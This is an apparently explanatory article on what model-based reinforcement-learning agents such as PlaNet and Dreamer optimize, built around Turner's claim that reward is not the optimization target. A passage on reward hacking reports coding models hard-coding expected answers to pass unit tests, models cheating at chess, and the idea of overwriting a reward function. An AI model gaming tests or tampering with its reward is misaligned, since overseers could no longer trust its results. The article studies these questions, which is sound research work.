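# What PlaNet, Dreamer and TD-MPC agents optimize: planning and training with learned reward models

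## Reward, policies and the claim that reward is not the optimization target

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error, using a numerical reward as feedback. PlaNet, the Dreamer family and TD-MPC are agents that also learn a model of their environment, including a model of the reward. They use this model to simulate what will happen, either to choose their next action or to train a policy on the simulated experience. Model-free agents adjust their behaviour directly from the rewards they receive, without such a model.

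The difference matters for a dispute in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that training a system with reward does not in general produce a system that pursues reward. The argument relies heavily on how model-free agents learn. An agent that chooses the action with the highest predicted reward appears to be a counterexample.

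### The parts of an agent

The agent is the program that chooses actions, and the environment is whatever it acts on, such as a video game or a simulated robot. At each time step the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. In the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning* and its lecture slides, Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward in the environment because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. So a reward function counts as part of the environment even if its code runs on the same machine as the agent.

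Agents usually aim for reward over multiple steps rather than just the next reward. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the return from time $t$ as $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward $r_t$ counts.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. In most current agents, the policy is a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$, called the actor. A value function $V(s)$ is the expected return if the agent starts in state $s$ and follows a particular policy. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy. A network that learns either function is called a critic.

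The agent usually does not see the whole state of the environment. A robot in a maze sees only its camera images, and two corridors may look identical. The agent therefore keeps a compact summary of its past observations and actions, called the latent state. A world model predicts how the latent state will change with each action, and a reward model (or reward head) predicts the environment reward from the latent state. Together they produce an imagined rollout, which is a sequence of latent states, actions and predicted rewards generated without interacting with the environment. The aim is to need fewer real interactions. As Murphy explains, model-free methods may need a great many interactions to find a good policy, which is a problem when each one wears out a robot. A model-based method first learns the transitions and rewards, then derives a policy from the learned model or searches ahead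 in it. In practice, learning and planning alternate, so that the agent can use a partly trained policy to decide which data to collect next.

### Three numbers that go by the name of reward

When people say that an agent "maximizes reward", they might mean the environment reward, the reward model's output, or the critic's estimate. Suppose an agent in a maze receives 1 when it reaches the exit and 0 on every other step, with $\gamma = 0.99$. When the exit's reward is fifteen steps away, the environment reward is 0 and a good reward model outputs roughly 0, but a good critic outputs about 0.86 ($0.99^{15}$).

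If a dead end is repainted to look like the exit, the environment reward there is still 0, but a reward model that recognises exits by their colour may output 0.9. A critic that learns from this model's predictions will pass the error back along the corridor and overestimate the value of the whole approach to the dead end.

The environment reward, the reward model and the critic can each go wrong in a different way. The environment reward is correct by definition, though it may be a poor measure of what the designer wanted. The reward model is fitted to recorded rewards, and its errors are largest where there is little data. The critic is often trained by temporal-difference learning, which moves $V(s)$ towards $r + \gamma V(s')$, where $s'$ is the next state. This target includes another of the critic's own estimates, so errors can spread from one state's estimate to another's. The correct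 value also depends on the policy. If the agent becomes clumsier, the value of the corridor falls even though the rewards haven't changed.

The term "reward model" causes confusion because it can also mean a network that supplies the reward. In the Minecraft project MineDojo, which Murphy describes, a network called MineCLIP scores recent video frames against a goal such as shearing a sheep. That score serves as environment reward and helps to train the agent. In PlaNet, Dreamer and TD-MPC, the reward model is part of the agent and predicts the reward that the environment supplies.

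### Where the reward enters in REINFORCE

REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient algorithm. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) proved that it adjusts the policy's weights along the gradient of expected reward in tasks with immediate reward and in certain limited kinds of task with delayed reward.

The agent plays an episode of $T$ steps with its current policy. For each step $k$ the algorithm adds up the return $G_k$ that followed, and then changes the weights:

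$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_{k=1}^{T} \gamma^{k-1}\,\bigl(G_k - b(s_k)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$$

The gradient at the right-hand end is the direction in weight space that makes the action the agent took more probable in that state. The step size $\eta$ is a small constant. The baseline $b(s_k)$, often a critic's estimate, makes the updates less noisy. It does not change their average direction, because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1 and so a constant push on all of them cancels out. Reward appears only inside $G_k$, where it affects how far the weights move, and whether forward or backward, along a direction computed from the policy network.

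For example, a policy might have a single weight $\theta$, starting at 0, and choose "left" with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which is initially one half. If it goes left and receives a reward of 1, the gradient is 0.5, so with a step size of 0.1 and no baseline, $\theta$ rises to 0.05 and the probability of going left rises to about 0.512. A reward of 10 with a step size of 0.01 would have produced the same weight, so nobody could recover the reward from the trained policy. The policy contains a slightly stronger tendency to go left, but not the reward itself.

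The trained network takes a state as input and outputs action probabilities, so it acts the same if the reward is switched off after training. This is also true of PPO, a later and widely used policy-gradient algorithm, which replaces the multiplier $G_k - b(s_k)$ with an estimate of the advantage, meaning how much better the action was than the policy's average in that state. A critic helps compute that estimate during training, but the actor can run without the critic afterwards.

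The REINFORCE update rule does not require a network to represent reward internally, but a large network might still develop such a representation if it helped in choosing actions.

### Turner's claim

Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward. In his pizza example, a reward optimizer would choose the reward of eating over the eating itself. Because the definition concerns choices, an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward or running an internal search for it.

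He then predicts that deep reinforcement-learning agents will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and primarily. He also regards a reward function as a reinforcement schedule, a set of occasions on which training changes the network, whereas he thinks many practitioners read it as a statement of how good each outcome is. He proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to avoid its pleasant associations. When a person rewards a robot for putting trash in a can, the update strengthens whatever the network was computing at the time, presumably things like recognising trash and moving the gripper towards it. If the network was not computing anything about reward, the update could not strengthen such a computation. He infers from this that a robot able to press its own reward button would have no particular motive to press it.

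The first version of Turner's essay said that policy gradients reinforce the computations that came before the reward. That is not true in general, and on 15 November 2022 he corrected the passage to say that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. This fits the formula better, because a gradient step changes the weights in whatever way makes an action more likely, and that change may create new computations.

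Turner rejects the objection that training should produce agents that seek reward because it selects for agents with high reward. By the same reasoning, humans should mostly care about inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on, because evolution selected for it. But humans mostly care about other things. Turner also gives a more concrete example, in which the agent gets reward in training if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selection for reward is then equally selection for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects.

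This shows that an agent selected for reward need not seek reward. It does not show that seeking reward is less likely than seeking some other goal, since both do equally well on the training data. To show that, Turner needs a further premise about which computations form first. He holds that an agent will come to optimize something that has correlated with reward in the past, such as tidy rooms, before it could come to optimize reward, and that an intelligent agent with such a goal would then avoid experiences that might replace that goal.

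Another objection is that convergence theorems guarantee, under certain conditions, that an algorithm will find the optimal policy for its reward function. In value iteration, for example, the algorithm keeps a table of values for all states and repeatedly passes each state's value back to its neighbours, so a huge reward anywhere eventually draws the policy towards it. Turner replies that if the theorems applied to people, everyone would end up travelling to the other side of the world to take a drug that was available there. He argues that they don't apply because one of their conditions is that the agent tries everything, and a real agent that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself. Without trying the drug, an agent doesn't receive the update that would make it seek the drug.

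The claim that reward is not the optimization target seems right for REINFORCE, since its update uses only rewards that the agent has received. The situation is different with a learned reward model, which predicts a reward for any latent state, including states that the agent has never visited. A planner can therefore choose actions to reach a reward that the model predicts but the agent has never received, though the prediction may be wrong.

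Turner accepts that reward can sometimes be a target. He expects capable agents to have some weaker, secondary values concerning reward, and he considers the best evidence against his view to be that some humans strongly value it. He also grants that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans by weighing all computable hypotheses about its environment, maximizes reward by definition, but he denies that real training leads towards anything like it.

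### The scope note and the later revision

When Turner wrote the 2022 essay, he had started from model-free methods and looked at "a few model-based setups". He thought the key lessons carried over, but allowed that the choice of algorithm might affect what the trained agent values. On 18 September 2023, he added a note at the top saying that the post addresses the model-free policy-gradient setting, including algorithms like PPO and REINFORCE. PlaNet, Dreamer and TD-MPC all fall outside that setting.

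In a footnote to a revised version of the essay, he considers agents outside its scope. He thinks AIXI would probably optimize reward, but he does not expect the same of Monte Carlo tree search in which a neural network evaluates the positions at the ends of the branches, as in the game-playing program AlphaZero. He and his critics later argued over this design. He suggests that the key factor is probably the fraction of the agent's computation that comes from search at runtime. He gives no threshold and no way to measure the fraction, so this is more a hunch than a criterion, but it does direct attention to what the agent computes when it acts.

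By 2025, language models writing code had begun to pass unit tests by putting the expected answers directly into the program. People called this "reward hacking", and many thought it refuted Turner's view. In a follow-up of 19 December 2025, he replied that the term covers two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to produce outputs that score well, as with the hard-coded answers. In reward optimization, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest possible number. His 2022 claim concerned reward optimization, and he argued that people had observed almost purely specification gaming.

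The distinction is sound but hard to apply. Turner concedes that different motives can produce identical behaviour, and that a model's written reasoning does not settle which motive is present. "To get higher reward, I should do X" might be a loose way of talking about doing well, or a repetition of texts about AI from the model's training data. It might also describe a step towards some other goal, or a real preference for reward. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post of March 2026, makes a related distinction between "task gaming" and "misspecified-reward exploitation". Its example is a paper that shows language models cheating at chess but includes no training or analysis of training. Such cheating is task gaming, and is not by itself evidence that a badly specified reward caused it.

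In the follow-up, Turner also withdrew one of his 2022 arguments. He had reasoned that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training, when the agent has not yet learned that reward exists. He now grants that this fails for language models, because they are trained on text about reward before they undergo reinforcement learning, which may then strengthen existing thoughts about reward. Partly for this reason, he considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously. He would consider this prediction wrong if a published system, given standard reinforcement learning and no instruction to maximize reward, picked reward without task completion more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks and tried to influence the reward signal.

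The withdrawn argument still applies to agents that start from random weights and learn from camera images, as PlaNet did. These agents have not been trained on text, but they may have a reward model, which their designers built in to represent reward.

### What "optimizes" can mean

"The agent optimizes X" can mean at least three things, and they come apart in practice.

Optimizing X can mean that X is the training objective, so the learning rule changes the weights in directions that raise the expected amount of X. REINFORCE optimizes the return from environment reward in this sense, as Williams proved. Training does not have to reach a maximum. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, also work with increases when they call a proxy reward unhackable if raising the expected return on the proxy can never lower the expected return on the true reward.

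Saying that an agent optimizes X can mean that it maximizes X when it acts, by computing X for several candidate actions or plans and choosing the one with the highest value. An agent trained by Q-learning, a model-free method that learns $Q(s,a)$ and has no separate actor, does this by taking the action with the largest $Q(s,a)$ at each step. It maximizes a critic's estimate, so the environment reward need not be available when it acts. A policy trained by REINFORCE does not choose actions this way.

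It can also mean that behaviour tracks X, so that changing X alone changes the behaviour to suit. Only an experiment can establish this, and the experimenter has to specify how much retraining the agent gets. If the experimenter trains a maze policy with a reward at the red exit, freezes its weights, and moves the reward to a blue door, the policy will keep walking to the red exit. If REINFORCE training then resumes, the policy may switch to the blue door, provided it happens to reach the door often enough to learn from it. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer is a test of tracking, in which reward and task call for different behaviour and the experimenter observes which one the agent follows.

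Much of the disagreement over the essay comes from switching between these meanings. The textbook's statement that the learner acts so as to maximize a numerical reward signal is plainly true of the training objective, but Turner reads it as a claim about the trained agent and objects. In the discussion under the essay, he recounts a disagreement with the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, who had said in a talk that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers. A commenter suggested that they were talking past each other, with Bengio describing what training searches for and Turner describing what the resulting policy does. Turner did not accept this. As he recalls, Bengio was confidently predicting how trained policies would behave in situations outside their training. If so, they did disagree about tracking, which no definition of reinforcement learning can settle. Olli Järviniemi,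 who reviewed the essay favourably, ended up somewhere between the two. He thinks it is not tautological that models will care about reward, but that various forms of reward-seeking are very likely.

For an agent that plans with a learned reward model, each meaning of "optimize" has to specify which quantity is optimized. When it acts, such an agent maximizes the reward model's output, or a sum of such outputs plus a critic's estimate at the end. If the reward in the maze moves to the blue door while the reward model stays frozen, the planner keeps walking to the red exit, as the REINFORCE policy does. If we then retrain only the reward model to predict reward at the blue door, the planner changes its route at the next step, without further practice at walking there.

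## PlaNet: choosing every action by searching for predicted reward

PlaNet, short for Deep Planning Network, is the simplest of these agents because it has neither an actor nor a critic. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to control simulated robots from camera images. PlaNet acts by model-predictive control (MPC), in which it uses its model to search for a short action sequence with high predicted reward, executes the first action, and searches again at the next step. It has to search every time because it doesn't store which action to take in each situation.

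### The world model

PlaNet receives colour images of 64 by 64 pixels and summarizes them in a latent state with two parts, a design called a recurrent state-space model (RSSM). The deterministic part $h_t$ consists of 200 numbers, which a recurrent network computes from the previous latent state and action: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$. The stochastic part $s_t$ consists of 30 numbers, which the model draws from a Gaussian distribution that depends on $h_t$. When a new image arrives, an encoder network uses it to narrow down $s_t$. Imagined rollouts have no new images, so the model draws $s_t$ based on $h_t$ alone.

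The deterministic part can carry information over many steps, which a chain of random draws would tend to lose. The stochastic part allows for several possible futures. A purely deterministic model predicts only one, which makes it easier for a planner to exploit the model's errors. When Hafner and colleagues trained versions with only one of the two parts, performance suffered on every task, and without the stochastic part the agent did not learn at all. They suggest that the stochastic part may matter because the tasks look random to an agent that cannot see the full initial state, or because the noise favours action sequences that still work when things go slightly differently.

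Two more networks take the latent state as input. The observation model reconstructs the camera image $o_t$, and the reward model predicts the reward $r_t$. PlaNet trains all of these networks together on recorded episodes, to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_q \sum_t \Bigl[\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, s_t) + \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, s_t) - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(s_t \mid h_t, o_t)\,\|\,p(s_t \mid h_t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

$q$ is the encoder's distribution over $s_t$ and $p$ is the model's. The first two terms are large when the model assigns a high probability to the image and reward that occurred. The last term, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's distribution over $s_t$ before the image is from the encoder's distribution after it, and penalizes the model for the difference. Without this term, the model could reconstruct the present well but predict the future poorly.

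The reward term is ordinary regression, because the reward model outputs a mean $\hat r_t$ with a fixed variance of 1, which makes $\ln p(r_t \mid h_t, s_t)$ equal to $-\tfrac{1}{2}(r_t - \hat r_t)^2$ plus a constant. If the model predicts 0.6, the error term is 0.08 when the actual reward is 1 and 0.18 when it is 0. Predicting the average reward minimizes the total squared error, so a well-trained reward model outputs 0.5 for a latent state where half the visits brought a reward of 1 and half brought 0.

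PlaNet uses the observation model only in training, since the planner needs predicted rewards but not predicted images. To test whether training needs image prediction, Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues (2020), in *Models, Pixels, and Rewards*, had PlaNet's model reconstruct only the central part of each image, or none of it, while it still received the whole image as input. Scores fell as the number of reconstructed pixels fell. A likely reason is that the model has thousands of pixel values to predict at each step but only one reward, which in some tasks is nearly always 0. Learning to predict images forces the latent state to encode where the robot's limbs are, even before the agent has received any reward.

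### The search, step by step

PlaNet searches with the cross-entropy method, a general technique for finding good solutions by repeated sampling. It needs no gradients. The paper's appendix gives a planning horizon of $H = 12$ steps, $J = 1000$ candidate sequences per round, $K = 100$ sequences to keep and $I = 10$ rounds. At each decision, the planner does the following:

1. It starts with a Gaussian distribution over action sequences, with mean 0 and variance 1 for every action at every step.
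2. It draws $J$ sequences of $H$ actions from this distribution.
3. It rolls each sequence forward in the world model from the current latent state, drawing one random trajectory per sequence.
4. It scores each sequence by adding up the mean rewards that the reward model predicts along the trajectory: $R^{(j)} = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \hat r^{(j)}_{t+k}$.
5. It keeps the $K$ sequences with the highest scores and fits a new Gaussian to them.
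6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has done $I$ rounds, then returns the mean of the final Gaussian for the first action.

The agent executes this action, receives a new image, updates its latent state and searches again from scratch. Discarding the old plan reduces the risk of getting stuck near a mediocre one. Choosing a single action takes ten rounds of 1000 sequences, or about 120,000 predicted rewards.

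The score has no discount factor and no term for anything after step $H$. The planner maximizes it only approximately, because it searches a small sample of the possible sequences and returns the average first action of many good ones. That average may not be the first action of any sequence the planner scored.

PlaNet also repeats each action for two to eight simulator steps, depending on the task, and adds the rewards from those steps into a single reward. Twelve planning steps therefore cover 24 simulator steps for a walking robot and 96 for a cart that has to swing up a pole. Each episode lasts 1000 simulator steps.

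PlaNet gathers its training data with the same planner. It begins with five episodes of random actions, then alternates between 100 training updates and one new episode, in which it adds a little random noise to each chosen action. This affects the reward model's quality because the planner leads the agent towards states with high predicted reward and so produces more data about those states. A version that collected all its data with random actions did worse on every task and failed on three of the six.

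### A reward just beyond the horizon

Suppose, for a small invented example, that an agent plans three steps ahead, considers three candidate sequences and keeps the best two. An action is a single number, such as the force on a cart, with negative numbers pushing left. The reward model would predict the following if someone ran it for four steps:

| Candidate | First action | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Score ($H=3$) | Step 4 |
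|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The planner keeps A and B and drops C. With $H = 4$, the scores would be 0.8, 1.3 and 10, so C would rank first. Even if the reward model can accurately predict the reward of 10, the planner with the shorter horizon never computes the prediction for step 4.

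The refitting then makes C harder to find. The new mean for the first action is 0.3, halfway between A and B, and the new standard deviation is 0.4 by the paper's formula. This reduces the chance of sampling a first action of −0.8 or lower from about 21% to about 0.3%.

Replanning helps if the chosen action happens to bring the large reward within three steps. Here it probably does not, since the agent goes right and the reward lies to the left. The agent might still reach the reward through exploration noise, or by following smaller rewards that lead toward it. If every candidate sequence has a predicted reward of almost 0, small errors in the reward model determine which sequences the planner keeps.

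### Results on six control tasks

Hafner and colleagues tested PlaNet on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots for comparing learning agents. According to *dm_control* (2020), nearly all rewards in the suite lie between 0 and 1 per step and episodes last 1000 steps, so the highest possible score is 1000, though this is usually unattainable. The reacher task, where an arm must touch a target, and the cup task, where a cup must catch a ball, have sparse rewards, meaning the agent receives none until it succeeds.

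PlaNet was compared with two model-free agents. A3C is a policy-gradient method with a critic. D4PG trains an actor to choose actions that have a high value under a learned $Q(s,a)$. The last row of the table shows PlaNet's search with the true simulator instead of the learned model.

| Agent | Episodes | Cartpole | Reacher | Cheetah | Finger | Cup | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 100,000 | 558 | 285 | 214 | 129 | 105 | 311 |
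| D4PG | 100,000 | 862 | 967 | 524 | 985 | 980 | 968 |
| PlaNet | 1,000 | 821 | 832 | 662 | 700 | 930 | 951 |
| Search in true simulator | 0 | 850 | 964 | 656 | 825 | 993 | 994 |

PlaNet beat A3C on all six tasks, although A3C received the robots' joint positions and velocities directly and PlaNet had only images. PlaNet averaged 816 over the tasks, while D4PG averaged 881 with 100 times as many episodes. Based on published learning curves, the researchers estimated that D4PG needed about 200 times as much data on average to reach PlaNet's final score, ranging from 40 times on the reacher to more than 500 times on the cheetah. *Introducing PlaNet* (Hafner, 2019), Google's announcement of an earlier version, gave a factor of 50.

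These were strong results for an agent that learned from images in 2019, but the ratio is rough. The scores for A3C and D4PG come from *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), which warns that the search for the best settings was not exhaustive and that better efficiency was probably possible. PlaNet, by contrast, used a number of action repeats chosen separately for each task.

The last row, where the search used a perfect model, helps separate the model's errors from the limits of the search. It averaged 880, only 64 points above PlaNet, so the learned model was good enough for these tasks. When the researchers replaced the ten rounds of search with a single round that took the best of 1000 random sequences, performance fell on all six tasks. At this strength of search, optimizing predicted reward more thoroughly still raised the environment reward.

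### What a short horizon costs

PlaNet's stated goal is to maximize the expected sum of rewards over a whole episode, but its planner counts predicted rewards over at most about a tenth of an episode. This hardly matters on some tasks. The simulated cheetah earns reward at each step for running fast, and a gait that works well over the next 48 simulator steps usually works well over the next thousand. The cup task has a sparse reward, but a catch takes little time, so the planner can find one.

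The world model predicted the cheetah's movements accurately for 50 steps, so it could support a longer horizon, but longer plans are harder to find. For a robot with six motors, a 12-step plan consists of 72 numbers and a 50-step plan consists of 300, yet the planner tries the same number of sequences in both cases. Hafner and colleagues varied the settings on the cheetah task using the true simulator, which eliminated model errors. A horizon of 6 steps gave poor results, about 8 was best, and much longer horizons made performance worse.

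*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Latent-Space Collocation* (2021) describes robot tasks with several stages and a reward only at the end, where good performance required a planning horizon of at least 50 steps. Planners that sample or adjust action sequences, as PlaNet does, often produced plans in which the robot never reached for the object. A planner that searched over latent states as well as actions did considerably better. Even when the reward lies within the horizon, a planner plans to reach it only if the search finds an action sequence that leads to it.

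Another result about the horizon is hard to interpret. Babaeizadeh and colleagues ran the cross-entropy method with the true simulator and a horizon of 12, and scored only 85 on the reacher, while planners with learned models scored between 480 and 801. The researchers attribute the low score to the short horizon and the sparse reward. But in the PlaNet paper, the true simulator scored 964 with the same nominal horizon. One known difference is that Babaeizadeh and colleagues tried 128 sequences per round, to save computation, where PlaNet tried 1000. The smaller search may have missed the target. The learned models may have done better because a network trained on a sparse reward tends to smooth it out, predicting a little reward near the target as well as on it, which would guide the search toward the target. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, an inaccurate reward model can sometimes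 be easier to plan with than an accurate one.

*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), a paper on PlaNet's successor, provides better evidence. It compared agents that learn the same kind of world model but use it to choose actions in different ways. PlaNet's search and an actor trained only on rewards within the horizon both produced shortsighted behaviour. They succeeded on tasks like walking, where quick reactions are enough, but did badly on tasks like hopping on one leg or swinging up a two-part pendulum. Adding a critic to estimate later rewards largely removed the problem. Since the search and the actor failed in the same way, the likely cause is their shared objective of maximizing reward only within the horizon.

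In the same experiments PlaNet averaged 332 over 20 tasks, far below its 816 on the original six. Part of the drop may come from the researchers' choice to repeat every action twice on all tasks, which meant that the same number of planning steps covered less time than before on four of the original six. The PlaNet paper had already proposed, as future work, learning a value function to estimate rewards beyond the planning horizon.

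### In what sense reward is the target

At each decision, PlaNet approximately solves

$$\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}} \; \sum_{k=1}^{H} \hat r(h_{t+k}, s_{t+k})$$

and executes the first action. The quantity it maximizes when it acts is the reward model's output, summed over a short horizon.

PlaNet's training adjusts its weights to predict images and rewards accurately, not to make rewards larger. A reward of 0 where the model had predicted 0.9 causes a large correction, whereas in REINFORCE without a baseline, an episode with no reward leaves the weights unchanged. PlaNet's training therefore does not reinforce any tendency to act in a particular way, so Turner's account of how reward strengthens the computations behind successful actions barely applies. The planner, which the designers wrote by hand, directs PlaNet's actions towards reward.

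A trained PlaNet with frozen weights would act the same if someone switched off the environment reward, as would a policy trained by REINFORCE, because PlaNet's encoder takes in images and past actions but not rewards. But Hafner points out that an agent without a policy network, such as PlaNet, benefits immediately when its model improves. Changing the model through further training can be difficult, though, and PlaNet adapted poorly to a changed reward in later experiments.

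Hafner and colleagues trained a single PlaNet agent on all six tasks without telling it which task it was facing. It learned more slowly than agents trained on one task each, but it solved all six. The agent used the same networks and search for every task. Its behaviour differed because the reward model predicted high reward for running in the cheetah scene and for catching the ball in the cup scene.

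These six tasks never separate reward from task completion, so they do not show whether PlaNet is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. But given how its algorithm works, PlaNet would go to a state that doesn't complete the task if the reward model predicted more reward there than for completing it, and the search found a way there within 12 steps. Turner also suggested that the share of computation spent on search at runtime might decide whether an agent is a reward optimizer. By that standard PlaNet is a very clear case, because its networks only make predictions and the search alone selects the action.

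So PlaNet targets predicted reward, but it does not maximize the return. In the example above, it gives up a reward of 10 for a total of 1.3 over the same four steps, even though its reward model could have predicted the 10.

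## Dreamer, versions 1 to 3: training a policy on imagined reward

PlaNet computes about 120,000 predicted rewards to choose one action, then discards them and repeats the process for the next. Dreamer uses the same kind of world model without the search. It trains an actor on imagined rollouts, and the actor picks each action in one pass through a small network. It also trains a critic to estimate the rewards beyond the end of a rollout, which PlaNet's planner ignores. Hafner and colleagues introduced version 1 in 2019. It needed about 3 hours of training per million environment steps, compared with 11 hours for PlaNet.

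*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) adapted Dreamer to video games. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presented version 3, which learns more than 150 tasks with one configuration. All three versions use nearly the same training loop and differ mainly in how they update the actor.

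### The training loop

Version 1 alternates between training updates and new episodes on the same schedule as PlaNet, but the current actor chooses the actions instead of a search. Dreamer stores the images, actions and environment rewards from every episode. Each update goes as follows:

1. Dreamer draws 50 recorded sequences of 50 steps each and adjusts the world model to predict their images and rewards, as PlaNet does.
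2. It takes the latent state at every step of these sequences as a starting point, which gives 2,500 starting points.
3. From each one it rolls the world model forward for 15 steps. At every step the actor picks an action and the model predicts the next latent state, without producing an image.
4. The reward model predicts a reward for each imagined state, and the critic estimates the return from it.
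5. Dreamer combines these numbers into a target for each state, called the λ-return.
6. It moves the critic's estimates towards the λ-returns.
7. It changes the actor's weights in the direction that raises the λ-returns.

The environment reward appears only in the first step, where the reward model learns to predict it. The actor then trains on the reward model's predictions.

Steps 6 and 7 leave the world model's weights unchanged. If the actor's update could also alter the reward model, it could easily raise the λ-returns by making the reward model predict more reward everywhere. With those weights fixed, the update can raise the returns only by changing which actions the actor chooses.

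Versions 2 and 3 also predict whether the episode will continue after each imagined state. Rewards after a predicted ending don't count, so an actor in an Atari game can learn to protect its last life even if the game gives no penalty for losing it.

### The λ-return

A rollout of 15 steps gives Dreamer a choice of targets for the critic. It could add one predicted reward to the critic's estimate for the next state, but that estimate may be poor early in training. It could add up all the predicted rewards and use the critic only at the end, but then the target depends on a long chain of random draws and model predictions. The λ-return is a weighted average of these targets and the ones in between. Dreamer computes it backwards from the last state $s_H$:

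$$V^\lambda_H = v(s_H), \qquad V^\lambda_t = \hat r_t + \gamma\bigl[(1-\lambda)\,v(s_{t+1}) + \lambda\,V^\lambda_{t+1}\bigr] \quad \text{for } t < H$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward and $v$ is the critic's estimate. With $\lambda = 0$ the formula gives the temporal-difference target, and with $\lambda = 1$ it uses every predicted reward in the rollout. All three versions set $\lambda = 0.95$. Versions 2 and 3 also multiply $\gamma$ by the prediction that the episode continues. The formula follows version 2. The *Nature* article prints $v(s_t)$ instead of $v(s_{t+1})$, apparently by mistake, since a state's target would then depend on its own estimated value rather than the next state's.

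Candidate C from the invented PlaNet example, with its reward of 10 one step beyond the horizon, shows what the formula does. Suppose Dreamer imagines the same three steps with $\gamma = 0.99$, and its critic has partly learned about the reward of 10:

| | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | $s_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | beyond the rollout |
| Critic's estimate | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
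| λ-return | 9.234 | 9.608 | 9.900 | 10 |

Working backwards:

- $V^\lambda_4 = 10$
- $V^\lambda_3 = 0 + 0.99\,(0.05 \times 10 + 0.95 \times 10) = 9.900$
- $V^\lambda_2 = 0 + 0.99\,(0.05 \times 6 + 0.95 \times 9.900) = 9.608$
- $V^\lambda_1 = 0 + 0.99\,(0.05 \times 4 + 0.95 \times 9.608) = 9.234$

The update moves the critic's estimate for $s_1$ from 2 towards 9.234. In later rollouts that end at $s_1$, the higher estimate will raise the targets for the states before it. This lets a reward influence actions taken much more than 15 steps before it.

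All of the 9.234 comes from the critic, because the predicted rewards within the rollout are 0. The critic also supplies most of the target when rewards are steady. Version 3 uses $\gamma = 0.997$, so a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted return of about 333. The first 15 steps contribute about 15 of that, or 4%, and the critic estimates the other 96%.

The critic's estimates ultimately come from predicted rewards too, except that in version 3 the critic also trains on recorded sequences with the environment's actual rewards. These sequences have a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for imagined rollouts. Hafner and colleagues added this for environments where rewards are hard to predict. Some environment reward therefore affects the actor's update through the critic, bypassing the reward model.

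### How each version updates the actor

**Version 1** calculates how the λ-return would change if each of the actor's weights changed slightly. It can do this because the actor, the world model, the reward model and the critic are all neural networks, whose slopes a computer can calculate. The actor's choice is random, but version 1 writes it as $a = \tanh(\mu(s) + \sigma(s)\,\epsilon)$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the actor's outputs and $\epsilon$ is a random number that does not depend on the weights. For any given $\epsilon$, the action changes smoothly with the weights $\theta$. The effect on the next predicted reward is then

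$$\frac{\partial \hat r(s_{t+1})}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial s_{t+1}} \cdot \frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial a_t} \cdot \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial \theta}$$

From right to left, the factors measure how the weights affect the action, how the action affects the next latent state, and how that state affects the predicted reward. Dreamer applies the same rule over the whole rollout, including the critic's estimates.

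Suppose the actor pushes a cart with a force of 0.5, and the model predicts a reward of $1 - (a - 0.8)^2$ for a force of $a$. The predicted reward is 0.91 and its slope is 0.6, so a slightly stronger push would earn more. Version 1 uses this slope to increase the force.

REINFORCE finds the direction by trying different forces. A force of 0.6 has a predicted reward of 0.96, which is 0.05 above 0.91, so the update makes that force more likely. A force of 0.4 has a predicted reward of 0.84, so the update makes it less likely. Averaged over many samples, these updates push the actor in the same direction as the slope, but each sample is noisy. For a robot with twelve motors, one REINFORCE sample gives a single score for the whole action, while the slope gives a direction for each motor. The slope is also still available when the actor has almost stopped varying its actions, whereas REINFORCE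 then has little to learn from because the predicted rewards barely differ.

The environment cannot supply this slope because it returns the reward only as a number. Some model-free agents, such as D4PG, get a slope from their critic instead. Dreamer does the same and also passes gradients through the predicted transitions between states.

However, the slope describes only the effect of small changes. If the predicted return is flat around the current rollout, the actor learns nothing from the slope, even if a large reward lies further away. A reward model that smooths out a sparse reward could help.

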